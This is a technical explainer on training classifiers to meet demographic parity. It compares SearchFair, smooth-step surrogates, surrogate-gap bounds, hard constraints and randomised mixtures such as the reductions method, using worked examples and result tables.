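- Train a classifier with λ = 0 and measure RD. If it is positive, use the hinge version of RD_κ as R. If it is negative, use −RD_δ.
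- Train another with λ = 1, and check that its RD has the opposite sign. If not, try a different range for λ or a different R.
- Train a classifier at the midpoint of the range, and keep the half in which RD changes sign. Repeat this step.
- At the end, return whichever endpoint of the remaining range has the smaller |RD|.

The experiments use ten repetitions, which narrow the range of λ to about a thousandth of its original width and require training twelve classifiers in all. Because κ is never negative, RD_κ is at least −1, so the hinge penalty cannot fall without limit, unlike a penalty on the score gap.

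The method relies on a theorem that the population risk difference of the trained classifier is a continuous function of λ. The proof has two steps. First, regularisation makes the training objective strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount m in every direction. If R stays between −B and B, a small change in λ can then move the best classifier only slightly:

distance between h_λ and h_λ′ ≤ √(8B/m) · √|λ − λ′|.

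Second, a small change in the classifier changes the acceptance rates only slightly if almost nobody in either group has a score of exactly 0. So if RD is positive at one λ and negative at another, it is exactly 0 at some λ in between, by the intermediate value theorem.

### How far the continuity theorem reaches

Besides strong convexity and a bounded R, the theorem assumes that each person's score changes continuously with the classifier and that the features in each group have a probability density. Lohaus and colleagues call the conditions technical but "not very restrictive". A squared penalty on the parameters provides the strong convexity. For linear rules, the theorem also requires that the search never reach the rule that gives everyone a score of 0.

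The density condition rules out purely categorical data. In the admissions example from the first section, the only feature is a high or low grade, so the possible risk differences are −0.03, 0 and 0.03, and RD jumps between them. The CelebA data have 38 yes/no features and no density either. With so many combinations of features, each jump is probably small, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

A developer also has to search on a sample, where RD changes in jumps and may differ from its population value. Lohaus and colleagues therefore describe the result as fair "up to sampling errors".

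The theorem also doesn't guarantee an accurate classifier, because RD may reach 0 only where the classifier accepts or rejects almost everyone. Lohaus and colleagues do prove that a linear rule with low loss and low RD exists under certain conditions. The rule classifies people by their similarity to a set of reference cases. The conditions require these similarities to separate the labels well and to give clear acceptances to both groups at nearly the same rate. These conditions assume much of what a developer would like to establish, and the proof doesn't show that SearchFair will find the rule.

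### Results on six datasets

The experiments used the same setup as the earlier comparison of linear constraints. The table gives averages over ten runs on test data for five of the six datasets. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, and the task is to predict whether police will arrest them again within two years. The last column shows the error rate of a classifier that gives everyone the same decision.

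| Dataset | Kernel | RD, no constraint | RD, SearchFair | Error, no constraint | Error, SearchFair | Error, same decision for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | linear | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| CelebA | radial | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Dutch | linear | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Dutch | radial | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Adult | linear | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
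| Adult | radial | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| COMPAS | linear | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| COMPAS | radial | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Communities | linear | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Communities | radial | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

SearchFair reduced the risk difference in every row, and only the radial kernel on COMPAS remained above 0.05. It was most useful on CelebA, where the linear constraints had barely reduced the risk difference and SearchFair added only two or three percentage points of error. The linear rule it found there had a score gap of 0.42, so a covariance limit of zero would have excluded it.

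On Adult and Communities, the fair classifiers made almost as many mistakes as a rule that ignores the features. The linear fair classifier did too on COMPAS, where Zafar and colleagues' linear constraint reached the same risk difference of 0.03 with a lower error rate of 0.42. On the sixth dataset, German credit records, the unconstrained risk difference was already 0.05 and SearchFair changed little. That test set has only 300 people, too few to distinguish the methods.

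The only other method reliably close to parity was a non-convex one by Andrew Cotter and colleagues. Its average risk difference on each of the six datasets was between 0.00 and 0.06, and its error rates were similar to SearchFair's. On Adult, it too was no more accurate than rejecting everyone, so the poor accuracy there is not unique to SearchFair's convex penalty.

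## Do smooth step functions solve the problem?

The straight line and the hinge keep rising as scores grow, while the step function never goes above 1. Several groups of researchers have therefore turned to smooth curves that level off near 0 for low scores and near 1 for high ones. With such a curve φ in place of the step function, the risk difference becomes

RD_φ = (average of φ(h(x)) in A) − (average of φ(h(x)) in B).

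With a smooth step function, one applicant can change a group's average by no more than one acceptance would, however extreme the applicant's score. But these functions are neither convex nor concave, so training may stop at a local optimum even for linear rules.

### Curves that level off

The standard smooth step function is the sigmoid, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Bendekgey and Sudderth proposed it as a surrogate for RD after finding little earlier work using it this way. For the eight applicants, the average of σ is 0.56 in A and 0.44 in B, so the surrogate gives 0.12, but the true risk difference is 0.5. The curve is too gentle for these scores because it turns a score of 1 into 0.73 and a score of −1 into 0.27, when the decisions are 1 and 0.

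Yao and colleagues multiply the score by a factor w before applying the sigmoid, which makes the curve steeper. With w = 5, the result for the eight applicants is 0.49.

*Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* uses the surrogate tanh(c · max(0, s)), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent and c is usually 3. It gives 0.496 for the eight applicants. The surrogate is 0 for every rejected applicant, so it has no slope there, and the gradient doesn't depend on how close a rejected applicant is to acceptance. At b = 0, the three applicants in B with scores of −1 therefore contribute nothing to the gradient, which comes almost entirely from the three accepted applicants in A. Gradient descent then tends to lower b until those three are rejected, which is known as levelling down.

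Khatti and colleagues start from a function of the score s that is 0 below −½, 1 above ½ and s + ½ in between. They round off its corners by replacing max(t, 0) with ½(t + √(t² + μ)), where μ is a small positive number, and call the result the smoothed step. They also multiply the score by a factor to make the curve steeper.

### Steeper curves have flatter ends

A steep curve matches the step function closely but brings back the flat stretches that made the step function unusable. The table shows this for σ(w·s) and the eight applicants.

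| w | Surrogate RD | Slope at a score of 0 | Slope at a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 1.25 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 0.00000004 |

The curve makes 90% of its rise within 2.9/w of the cut-off. At w = 20 this distance is 0.15, so only people with scores between −0.15 and 0.15 have much influence on the gradient. None of the eight applicants is in that range. In a large dataset a few people will be, but a gradient that depends on so few people is noisy.

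Yao and colleagues warn that a very large w makes training harder. They choose w from 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 by measuring fairness on a validation set, which is data held back for such choices. But Khatti and colleagues report no extra difficulty with a factor of 50. The smoothed step has an advantage here because its slope shrinks with the square of the distance from the cut-off rather than exponentially. With μ = 0.01 and a factor of 20, its slope at a score of 1 is about 0.0001, some 3,000 times that of the sigmoid.

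### How far the true risk difference can be from the surrogate

The surrogate gap is RD − RD_φ. To bound it, suppose that φ always lies between 0 and 1 and is within γ of the step function for every person in the data. Accepted people then have values of at least 1 − γ, and rejected people have values of at most γ. If a is A's acceptance rate, it follows that

(1 − γ)·a ≤ average of φ in A ≤ (1 − γ)·a + γ,

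and the same holds for B with its acceptance rate b. Subtracting the upper limit for B from the lower limit for A gives

RD_φ ≥ (1 − γ)·RD − γ.

The same argument with the groups exchanged covers a negative RD. So if training brings |RD_φ| down to ε or less,

|RD| ≤ (ε + γ)/(1 − γ).

This bound cannot be improved in general. Suppose A and B each contain four people. In A, one person has a surrogate value of 0.8 and the other three have values near 0. In B, everyone has a value of 0.2. Both averages are about 0.2, so ε is about 0, and γ is 0.2. The classifier accepts one person in A and nobody in B, so RD is 0.25, which equals 0.2/0.8.

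The 2024 version of Yao and colleagues' paper gives a smaller bound, ε/2 + γ, and the 2025 version of Khatti and colleagues' paper gives ε + γ. Both come to 0.20 in this example, which is too low. They are also too low for the eight applicants. At w = 1, ε is 0.12 and γ is 0.27, so the printed bounds are 0.33 and 0.39, but RD is 0.5. The corrected bound is 0.53.

The errors come from moving between two scales. In their proof, Yao and colleagues treat φ as a curve through the origin with φ(−s) = −φ(s), such as one that runs from −1 to 1, but the sigmoid runs from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at the origin. Khatti and colleagues convert the sigmoid to the −1 to 1 scale with 2φ − 1. This doubles its distance from the step function to 2γ, but they still use γ in their proof. Correcting these errors gives a bound of ε + 2γ in both proofs. That bound is valid, but whenever it is below 1, it is looser than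 (ε + γ)/(1 − γ).

### People near the cut-off

For the sigmoid, the bound at ε = 0 simplifies to

|RD| ≤ e^(−w·m),

where m is the distance from the cut-off to the nearest score. To guarantee |RD| ≤ 0.05, w·m must be at least 3. At w = 5, nobody's score may then lie between −0.6 and 0.6, which is unrealistic for a dataset with thousands of people.

Yao and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem that allows k exceptions, which are points too close to the cut-off. For a sigmoid, the bound rises by half the share of exceptions in A plus half the share in B. If 5% of each group are exceptions, it rises by 0.05.

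Yao and colleagues interpret this theorem as a reason to deal with extreme scores, which they expect to lower k. But people with extreme scores satisfy the condition easily, because a steep sigmoid is almost exactly 0 or 1 for them. People near the cut-off don't satisfy it easily, and their plots show that most scores are close to the cut-off.

Training can also move people into the range where the surrogate is wrong. For the eight applicants with w = 5, raising b from 0 brings the surrogate risk difference to 0 at b = 1.14. The three applicants in B who had scores of −1 now have scores of 0.14, which the sigmoid turns into 2/3. Both groups now average 0.75, which is perfect parity under the surrogate. But the classifier accepts everyone in B and three of four in A, so the true RD is −0.25. A steeper curve does not help, because for every w the surrogate reaches 0 at b = 1 + 0.69/w, where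 the true RD is still −0.25.

With only four people per group, three of them can distort the result badly. In a large sample with scores spread smoothly around the cut-off, the errors just above and just below it partly cancel, and a steep sigmoid usually approximates RD much more closely than in the worst case. But like Donini and colleagues' bound, the bound on the surrogate gap can be calculated only after training, when the developer can measure RD directly.

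### Extreme scores and runaway penalties

Smooth steps improve on the straight line for extreme scores. Yao and colleagues trained logistic regression with and without the covariance constraint, and classed 7.61% of the test scores on Adult, 5.12% on COMPAS and 0.82% on the bank data as extreme. The classifiers accepted nearly all of the people with these scores, and a sigmoid gives each person accepted a value close to 1.

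Bendekgey and Sudderth show that whether a penalty can break down depends on the surrogate's slope at very high and very low scores. Like the straight line, other curves can have a critical λ, which is inversely proportional to their slope far from the cut-off. A sigmoid is flat at both ends, so this kind of breakdown cannot occur. The function max(0, s) is flat only on the left, and training did break down when Bendekgey and Sudderth used it to enforce equality of opportunity on COMPAS.

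Neural networks make the problem worse because they can learn a feature with a very low critical λ. Bendekgey and Sudderth trained a large image network from scratch to recognise smiles in the CelebA photographs, with a penalty on the gap between men and women. With the linear penalty, training broke down almost immediately, and the average log loss was about 1,000 times that of the other methods. The breakdown was less severe for networks pretrained on other data, including a language model trained to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews.

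Besides the sigmoid, they proposed two surrogates based on log(1 + e^s), a smooth function similar to the hinge. One of them, the log-sigmoid sum, replaces κ in the convex upper bound RD_κ with this function divided by log 2. It gives 1.88 for the eight applicants, only slightly tighter than the hinge's 2. Its penalty is bounded below, like the hinge's, but is also smooth.

The log-sigmoid difference uses log(1 + e^s) for people with negative labels and −log(1 + e^(−s)) for people with positive labels. These are the terms of the ordinary log loss, up to sign, so the penalty only changes each case's weight. The weights are as follows, where p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of the data.

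| Label | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 − λ/p_A | 1 + λ/p_B |
| Negative | 1 + λ/p_A | 1 − λ/p_B |

If the groups are equal in size and λ is 0.1, wrongly accepting someone in A has a weight of 1.2 and wrongly rejecting someone in A has a weight of 0.8, with the reverse in B. Training a linear rule stays convex as long as no weight is negative, which requires that λ not exceed the smaller group's share. The method gives no guarantee about RD, but it performed very well in the experiments.

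The surrogates with stronger guarantees did slightly worse. The log-sigmoid sum had a higher log loss, perhaps because it penalises confident predictions. The sigmoid was slightly less accurate on the large datasets, which Bendekgey and Sudderth tentatively attribute to additional local optima. The sigmoid's guarantee is also weak. Since 2σ(s) is never below the step function, RD ≤ 2·RD_σ + 1, where RD_σ is the sigmoid surrogate. To guarantee RD ≤ 0.05 with this bound, a developer would have to reduce the surrogate to −0.475, far in favour of the other group.

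### Measured differences between surrogates

Yao and colleagues compared surrogates by adding each as a penalty to a linear classifier. The table shows absolute risk differences on test data, with accuracy in brackets.

| Surrogate | Adult | Bank | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.182 (0.838) | 0.192 (0.910) | 0.281 (0.666) |
| Straight line | 0.060 (0.810) | 0.037 (0.892) | 0.039 (0.636) |
| Hinge | 0.051 (0.808) | 0.035 (0.891) | 0.033 (0.625) |
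| Log-sigmoid | 0.052 (0.808) | 0.043 (0.894) | 0.039 (0.629) |
| Sigmoid | 0.033 (0.802) | 0.021 (0.889) | 0.034 (0.629) |
| Scaled sigmoid | 0.029 (0.805) | 0.014 (0.889) | 0.030 (0.627) |

On Adult, the sigmoids left roughly half as much risk difference as the straight line did, with accuracy less than one percentage point lower. On COMPAS, all the surrogates did about equally well. The risk differences on the bank data had standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.04, so the ranking of the surrogates there is uncertain.

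The advantage of the scaled sigmoid over the plain one is at most 0.007, well within the variation between runs. Part of it could come from choosing w for fairness, an extra adjustment that the other surrogates did not have. On COMPAS, this choice was based on a validation set of about 260 people. With a set that small, the 95% confidence interval for RD is about ±0.12, which is too wide to tell one value of w from another.

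Yao and colleagues also tried to remove the surrogate gap during training by multiplying group B's surrogate values by a factor. After each round of training, they calculated the factor that makes the surrogate equal to the true RD, then trained again. For the eight applicants with the plain sigmoid, the factor is 0.14. The surrogate then equals the true RD of 0.5, but only for the current decisions. Changes in B's scores also have 14% of their former effect on the surrogate. On Adult, this procedure reduced RD from 0.060 to 0.053 for the straight line but raised it from 0.029 to 0.037 for the scaled sigmoid.

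*Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* reports tests of the hyperbolic tangent on Adult, COMPAS, Dutch and CelebA. The training method treats accuracy and fairness as separate goals and searches at each step for a direction that improves both. The fairness goal includes a small amount of ordinary log loss, because otherwise a classifier could meet it by rejecting everyone. The resulting models became much fairer and lost little accuracy, while the methods that reached lower risk differences often did so by making nearly constant predictions. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the surrogate, because these models were neural networks and the results for the competing methods came from Lohaus and colleagues' experiments with linear and kernel classifiers.

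### Hard constraint or penalty?

With a penalty, the developer chooses λ, trains the model, measures RD and tries again. A hard constraint lets the developer state the limit on RD directly. Some models also cannot be obtained with a penalty.

| Model | Loss | RD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0 |

With τ = 0.1, a hard constraint selects model 2. A penalty of λ·RD selects model 1 if λ is below 0.5 and model 3 if it is above, and never selects model 2. A penalty on the square of RD would select model 2 for λ between 2 and 4, but for some other sets of models, no value of λ would make that penalty select the same model as the hard constraint.

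Hard constraints need an accurate surrogate because the limit applies to the surrogate, not to the decisions. Khatti and colleagues combined the two, using an optimisation method that replaces the constraints with straight-line approximations at each step and solves the simpler problem. They again required a minimum ratio of acceptance rates on Adult and the law-school data, where the sensitive attribute is race.

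With unscaled scores, the smoothed step almost achieved the required ratio, while the sigmoid fell far short. Multiplying the scores by 50 made both surrogates match it closely.

The range of the scores probably explains the sigmoid's failure. The models output a probability, and the score is that probability minus a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, every score lies between −0.5 and 0.5, where the unscaled sigmoid rises only from 0.38 to 0.62. The ratio of two group averages can then never fall below 0.61, so setting a minimum ratio lower than that has no effect. A developer must therefore choose a scaling factor to suit the range of the scores.

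Khatti and colleagues compared the hard constraint with a penalty on the squared surrogate risk difference. The constrained models met the required ratios with little loss of accuracy. With the penalty, a larger weight did not always make the law-school model fairer, and accuracy fell more than with the constraint. The researchers think the results were erratic because the optimisation problems become harder as the weight grows. These results support using hard constraints on these two datasets, although a different optimiser might handle the penalty better.

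The results mainly concern training data, though Khatti and colleagues report similar figures for test data. They also provide little evidence about a tolerance of 0.05. At a minimum ratio of 0.8, the risk difference can still be close to 0.2 on the law-school data, where 92% of one group and 72% of the other have positive labels. Accuracy is not very informative on this data either, since accepting everyone is correct for 89% of the training cases.

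The smoothed step was also slow. Training runs on Adult averaged 380 minutes on a laptop, compared with 217 for the sigmoid and 149 for the covariance. Khatti and colleagues argue that hard constraints save time overall because the developer does not have to search for a penalty weight.

### Equal average probabilities

Many classifiers output a probability p(x) that a person's label is positive, and it is common to constrain the groups' average probabilities instead of their acceptance rates. Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *FAIRRET*, provide penalties of this kind for PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks. One of them starts from

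| (average of p(x) in the group) / (average of p(x) overall) − 1 |

for each group and combines the results into a single number. Dividing by the overall average prevents the model from reducing the penalty by lowering everyone's probability in proportion. Another kind of penalty measures how far the model is from the closest one that meets the fairness condition.

If the probability is σ(h(x)), as in logistic regression, the gap in average probability is the sigmoid surrogate with w = 1, which is 0.12 for the eight applicants. An employer who accepted each applicant at random with these probabilities would have an expected risk difference of 0.12, but one who accepted everyone with a probability above 0.5 would have a risk difference of 0.5. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that parity of probabilities only approximates parity of decisions, and that a closer approximation makes the gradient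 less useful.

Equal average probabilities therefore do not limit RD at a cut-off. The 2026 guarantees from Troxell and colleagues and from *FairSplit* have the same limitation. Requiring equal averages can also exclude a classifier that meets demographic parity. For example, if group A has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 and group B has 0.6 and 0.1, a cut-off of 0.5 accepts half of each group, but the averages differ by 0.3.

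The constraint can also make the probabilities less accurate. If a model's probabilities are correct on average within each group, the group averages equal the base rates. With base rates of 60% and 40%, a model with equal averages must underestimate repayment in one group, overestimate it in the other, or both. A lender that also uses the probabilities to set interest rates or estimate losses would carry over those errors.

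## Does mixing several classifiers remove the non-convexity?

An employer who picks between two classifiers at random can reach acceptance rates that neither produces alone. For the eight applicants, using b = 0 (RD 0.5) with probability 1/3 and b = 2 (RD −0.25) with probability 2/3 gives both groups an expected acceptance rate of 3/4, so the expected risk difference is 0. No single value of b gives a risk difference of 0 without accepting everyone or no one.

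A mixture Q uses classifier h with probability Q(h). Because RD is linear in acceptance probabilities, the mixture's expected risk difference is the weighted average Σ Q(h) · RD(h), and its expected error rate is averaged in the same way. Minimising the expected error rate subject to |RD| ≤ τ is then a linear problem in Q, with no separate feasible regions and no local optima worse than the global one. But the problem has one unknown for every possible classifier, far too many to list, so practical methods build the mixture one classifier at a time.

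### Putting a price on the gap

These methods use Lagrange multipliers, which work like prices. The learner, meaning the training program, minimises

L(h) + λ · RD(h),

where λ is the price of one unit of risk difference. A positive λ makes accepting people in A more expensive and accepting people in B cheaper. With an ordinary penalty, the developer fixes λ in advance. Here λ changes during training, rising while A has the higher acceptance rate and falling while B does.

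Suppose the eight applicants' labels match the decisions at b = 0, so that rule makes no mistakes.

| Rule | Share of mistakes | RD | Cost at λ = 0.4 | Cost at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| b = 2 | 0.375 | −0.25 | 0.275 | 0.225 |
| Accept everyone | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The remaining rules add nothing new, since b = −2 has the same objective value as b = 2, and rejecting everyone has the same value as accepting everyone. When the multiplier on the RD is below 0.5, the learner chooses b = 0, which favours A, so the multiplier rises. Above 0.5 it chooses b = 2, which favours B, so the multiplier falls. At 0.5 the two rules tie, but neither has an RD of 0, so the learner keeps switching between them. The mixture of the two has an RD of 0 and an expected error of 0.25, half that of the best single rule with an RD of 0.

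Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, describe constrained training as a game in which one player chooses the model and the other sets the Lagrange multipliers, which are the weights on the constraint violations. In a convex problem, the game has an equilibrium with a single model, but a non-convex problem may not have one. In their counterexample, the model has two parameters confined to a rectangle. Whatever the multipliers, the model that minimises the weighted objective lies at a corner of the rectangle, and all four corners violate the constraints. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, warn that training may then oscillate between solutions without converging. If the players may choose at random from several options, an equilibrium exists under general conditions.

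### The reductions method

Alekh Agarwal and four colleagues turned this game into a training method in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. It reduces fair classification to a series of ordinary classification problems with weighted cases. For two groups and a limit on RD, each round has three steps:

- Compute λ from the risk differences of the classifiers trained so far.
- Change the cost of accepting each person according to λ and the person's group.
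- Train a classifier that minimises the total cost, and measure its RD by counting decisions.

The costs follow from writing RD as a sum over people. Let p_A and p_B be the groups' shares of the data. Accepting someone in A adds λ/p_A to that person's cost, and accepting someone in B subtracts λ/p_B. Rejecting someone costs 1 if the label is positive and 0 otherwise, as before. Each case's weight is the difference between its two costs, the same weight as in Bendekgey and Sudderth's log-sigmoid difference. For example, a positive case in A has a weight of 1 − λ/p_A. If a weight is negative, the reductions method reverses the label and uses the absolute value. With λ = 0.6 and equal groups, the weight in this example is −0.2, so the learner treats the case as negative with a weight of 0.2.

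The price has two parts, λ₊ for the limit RD ≤ τ and λ₋ for −RD ≤ τ, and λ is λ₊ − λ₋. Each part depends on a running total of past violations. After each round, θ₊ grows by η · (RD − τ) and θ₋ by η · (−RD − τ), where η is a step size, and

λ₊ = λ_max · e^θ₊ / (1 + e^θ₊ + e^θ₋),

with θ₋ in the numerator for λ₋. The constant λ_max is an upper limit on the sum of the two prices. Adding to θ multiplies e^θ, which is why this update has the name exponentiated gradient.

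The following rounds use the eight applicants, with τ = 0, λ_max = 3 and η = 0.4. Ties between b = 2 and b = −2 are broken in favour of b = 2.

| Round | λ | Rule chosen | RD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | b = 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.40 | b = 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.78 | b = 2 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.59 | b = 2 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 0.40 | b = 0 | 0.5 |

From round 2 onwards, the same three choices repeat, with b = 0 once and b = 2 twice. The method returns a mixture that gives every round's classifier the same probability. The mixture's risk difference is 0.05 after ten rounds and approaches 0 with more rounds.

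The published version limits the distance between each group's acceptance rate and the overall rate. For two groups, this distance is p_B · |RD| for group A and p_A · |RD| for group B. A developer who wants |RD| ≤ τ should therefore set that limit to τ times the larger group's share, or τ/2 if the groups are equal in size.

### How good is the guarantee?

The method stops when neither player could gain more than a chosen amount ν by changing its average choice. The mixture's expected error is then at most 2ν above that of the best fair mixture, and it exceeds each fairness limit by at most (1 + 2ν)/λ_max. Both bounds also include a sampling error, which typically shrinks with the square root of the number of people. In the fairness bound, this error depends on the size of each group, so a small group weakens the guarantee.

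For two groups, *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* proves that the method needs at most 16 · λ_max² · ln 5 / ν² rounds. With ν = 0.01, keeping the excess over the limit below 0.05 requires a λ_max of about 20, which makes the bound roughly 107 million rounds. This is a worst case, and the small example above needed only ten rounds, but a developer who stops after a few dozen should rely on the measured gap instead of the theorem.

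A more serious condition is that in every round the learner must find the classifier with the smallest weighted count of mistakes, which is NP-hard for linear rules. Mixing removes the non-convexity that comes from the fairness limit, but not that of the original classification problem. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan prove a version of the theorem for an imperfect solver, in which the guarantee on the final loss weakens by ρ if each model's weighted count is within ρ of the minimum. For standard training programs, nobody knows ρ in advance.

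In practice, developers use ordinary programs such as logistic regression, which replace the step function in the weighted loss with a surrogate. The penalties for exceeding the fairness limit still depend on counts of actual decisions, so they reflect a large gap even when the surrogate is poor, although the learner may fail to find the classifiers needed to close it. The method works with many kinds of model. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on methods for reducing bias, the version in the software library Fairlearn only needs a base program that can train and predict. That program needs no information about the fairness limit or the groups.

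Agarwal and colleagues tested the reductions method with logistic regression and boosted decision trees on Adult, Dutch, COMPAS and law-school data. They compared it with changing the weights of the training cases once, changing some labels before training, and correcting a trained classifier's decisions. Within statistical uncertainty, it matched or beat all three. Changing the weights once often left a substantial gap. Correcting the decisions removed the gap but sometimes caused more errors. Most methods reduced the gap with little loss of accuracy, except on Dutch, where errors rose the most in relative terms. All the classifiers had access to group membership, so the results do not show how the method performs without that access.

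They also tried a simpler version that trains one classifier for each of several fixed values of the Lagrange multiplier and keeps the best. It sometimes missed the smallest gaps on the training data but came very close to the full method on test data. For the eight applicants, it can only find b = 0, b = 2 or b = −2, so its smallest |RD| is 0.25. It also takes a lot of computation with more groups, since four groups require a search over three multipliers.

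In *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026), Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco extended the method to decisions with more than two outcomes and to several fairness definitions at once. They report fairness improvements of up to 92% in tests on ten datasets. The extension works because each added condition is also linear in the mixture.

### A surrogate for the learner only

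The true RD provides no gradient for training a neural network, but if both players use a surrogate instead, the Lagrange multipliers enforce the limit on the surrogate rather than on the RD. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan noticed that only the learner needs a gradient. The other player can adjust the multipliers by counting the model's decisions and checking whether the true RD exceeds the limit.

Their proxy-Lagrangian therefore gives the players different objectives. The learner minimises

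w₀ · loss + w₁ · (surrogate for RD − τ) + w₂ · (surrogate for −RD − τ),

while the other player chooses the weights, which add up to 1, to maximise

w₁ · (RD − τ) + w₂ · (−RD − τ).

If a surrogate overestimates the gap, the weights still fall once the true gap is within the limit. The final mixture draws each saved model with probability proportional to its w₀, so models saved during periods of heavy violation are drawn less often.

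Because one player's gain is no longer the other's loss, an ordinary equilibrium is computationally hard to find. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan use a weaker kind, in which the player who sets the weights could not have done better by consistently replacing one choice with another. They prove that the resulting mixture nearly satisfies the true limits, and that its loss is at most slightly above that of the best model that satisfies the *surrogate* limits.

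That comparison can be uninformative for demographic parity. The surrogates must be upper bounds, and with the hinge pair no classifier satisfies both surrogate limits for any τ below 1. The condition that keeps w₀ away from zero then fails too, and the fairness bound, which divides by the average w₀, may become useless. The case for using the method on RD therefore rests mainly on experiments. It is the non-convex method that came close to parity on all six datasets in Lohaus and colleagues' comparison.

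An experiment by Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan shows what the separate objectives contribute. They trained linear models on Adult and required that, among people with positive labels, the acceptance rate in each of four groups be at least 95% of the overall rate. This is a version of equality of opportunity. The table gives test results for the two groups that fell short without a constraint.

| Training | Models in mixture | Error | Women | Black people |
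|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1 | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Surrogate for both players | 3 | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Surrogate for the learner only | 3 | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

Using the surrogate for both players pushed both groups well past the target and raised the error. When the weights were based on the true rates, the mixture reached 95% on the training data and narrowly missed it on the test data, without raising the error.

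### Two classifiers are enough

A mixture of 100 neural networks would be awkward to store and run. Cotter and colleagues prove that a mixture never needs more than m + 1 models to handle m constraints. After training, the developer measures the loss and constraint violations of every saved model, then solves a small linear programme to find the probability of using each model that gives the lowest average loss while satisfying the constraints on average. There is always a best solution that uses at most one more model than the number of constraints it meets with equality. In the Adult experiment, this reduced 100 models to three and also lowered the error.

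For the risk difference between two groups, an optimal mixture needs even fewer classifiers, at most two. When τ is positive, RD cannot equal both τ and −τ, so the mixture reaches at most one limit. When τ = 0, the two limits reduce to the single equation RD = 0, and two classifiers again suffice, as with b = 0 and b = 2.

### Related methods

Goh, Cotter and colleagues (2016), in *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints*, had already combined multipliers with randomised decisions, using a single linear model. It accepts a person with score s with probability

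max(0, min(1, ½ + s)),

the ramp that Khatti and colleagues later smoothed. For the eight applicants, b = 7/6 raises three scores in B to 1/6, which the ramp turns into a probability of 2/3. This model makes the same randomised decisions as the mixture of b = 0 and b = 2.

The ramp is not convex, so Goh and colleagues solve a series of convex approximations, much as the convex-concave method does. Like that method, theirs may stop at a local optimum. They solve each approximation with multipliers and a weighted support vector machine. On the Adult dataset, their method was more accurate than Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint at every ratio of acceptance rates, and it reached ratios that the constraint did not reach at any covariance limit. They also found that accepting everyone with a positive score worked better in practice than randomising, even though it loses the guarantee.

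Celis and colleagues use multipliers for fairness measures that the reductions method cannot handle, such as the false discovery rate. They require every group's rate to lie between a lower and an upper limit, which becomes a linear condition after multiplying by the rate's denominator. They then solve the problem for a family of such limits. Their method produces the same kind of linear problem for demographic parity. For example, limiting both acceptance rates to between 0.50 and 0.55 guarantees |RD| ≤ 0.05. But RD is already linear, so searching over limits brings little benefit.

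Boosting also combines many classifiers, but by a weighted vote, so its decisions are deterministic. The AdaBoost algorithm trains a series of simple rules, giving more weight to cases that earlier rules got wrong. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, replace these weights in each round with the closest weights that satisfy a fairness condition. They prove that how much this slows training depends on how far the weights move. If a rule is right on 60% of the adjusted weight, its edge over chance is 0.10. If the adjustment reduces the guaranteed edge by 0.04, to 0.06, the bound takes nearly three times as many rounds to reach the same loss.

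Asiaee and Aryan stress that the method gives no guarantee about the classifier's RD, because the fairness condition applies to the training weights. In their experiments, the method could reduce RD on Adult and German credit data, but the reductions method could reach smaller gaps while losing more accuracy.

### Objections to deciding by chance

The mixture for the eight applicants treats five of them the same way every time. The other three, who are in B and have scores of −1, each have a one-in-three chance of rejection. If they also have identical features, the employer may accept one and reject another solely because of the random draw. In *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta (2019) also object that stochastic classifiers are hard to test and debug, and that people can try again to get a different result. A spammer can defeat a filter that catches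 each message 99% of the time by sending hundreds of copies. An applicant with a 2/3 chance of acceptance who applies twice has an 8/9 chance of being accepted at least once.

The guarantee also applies to the average over many draws. If the employer draws one rule for the whole group of eight, RD is either 0.5 or −0.25, never 0. Drawing separately for each applicant gives exact parity only when two of the three are accepted, which has a probability of 4/9. Separate draws largely average out in large groups. In a group of 1,000 people, the acceptance rate varies across draws with a standard deviation of at most 0.016.

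A mixture of yes/no decisions also ranks people poorly, because it gives the same acceptance probability to everyone its classifiers treat alike. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that models from the reductions method did much worse when judged by how well they ranked people rather than by their accuracy.

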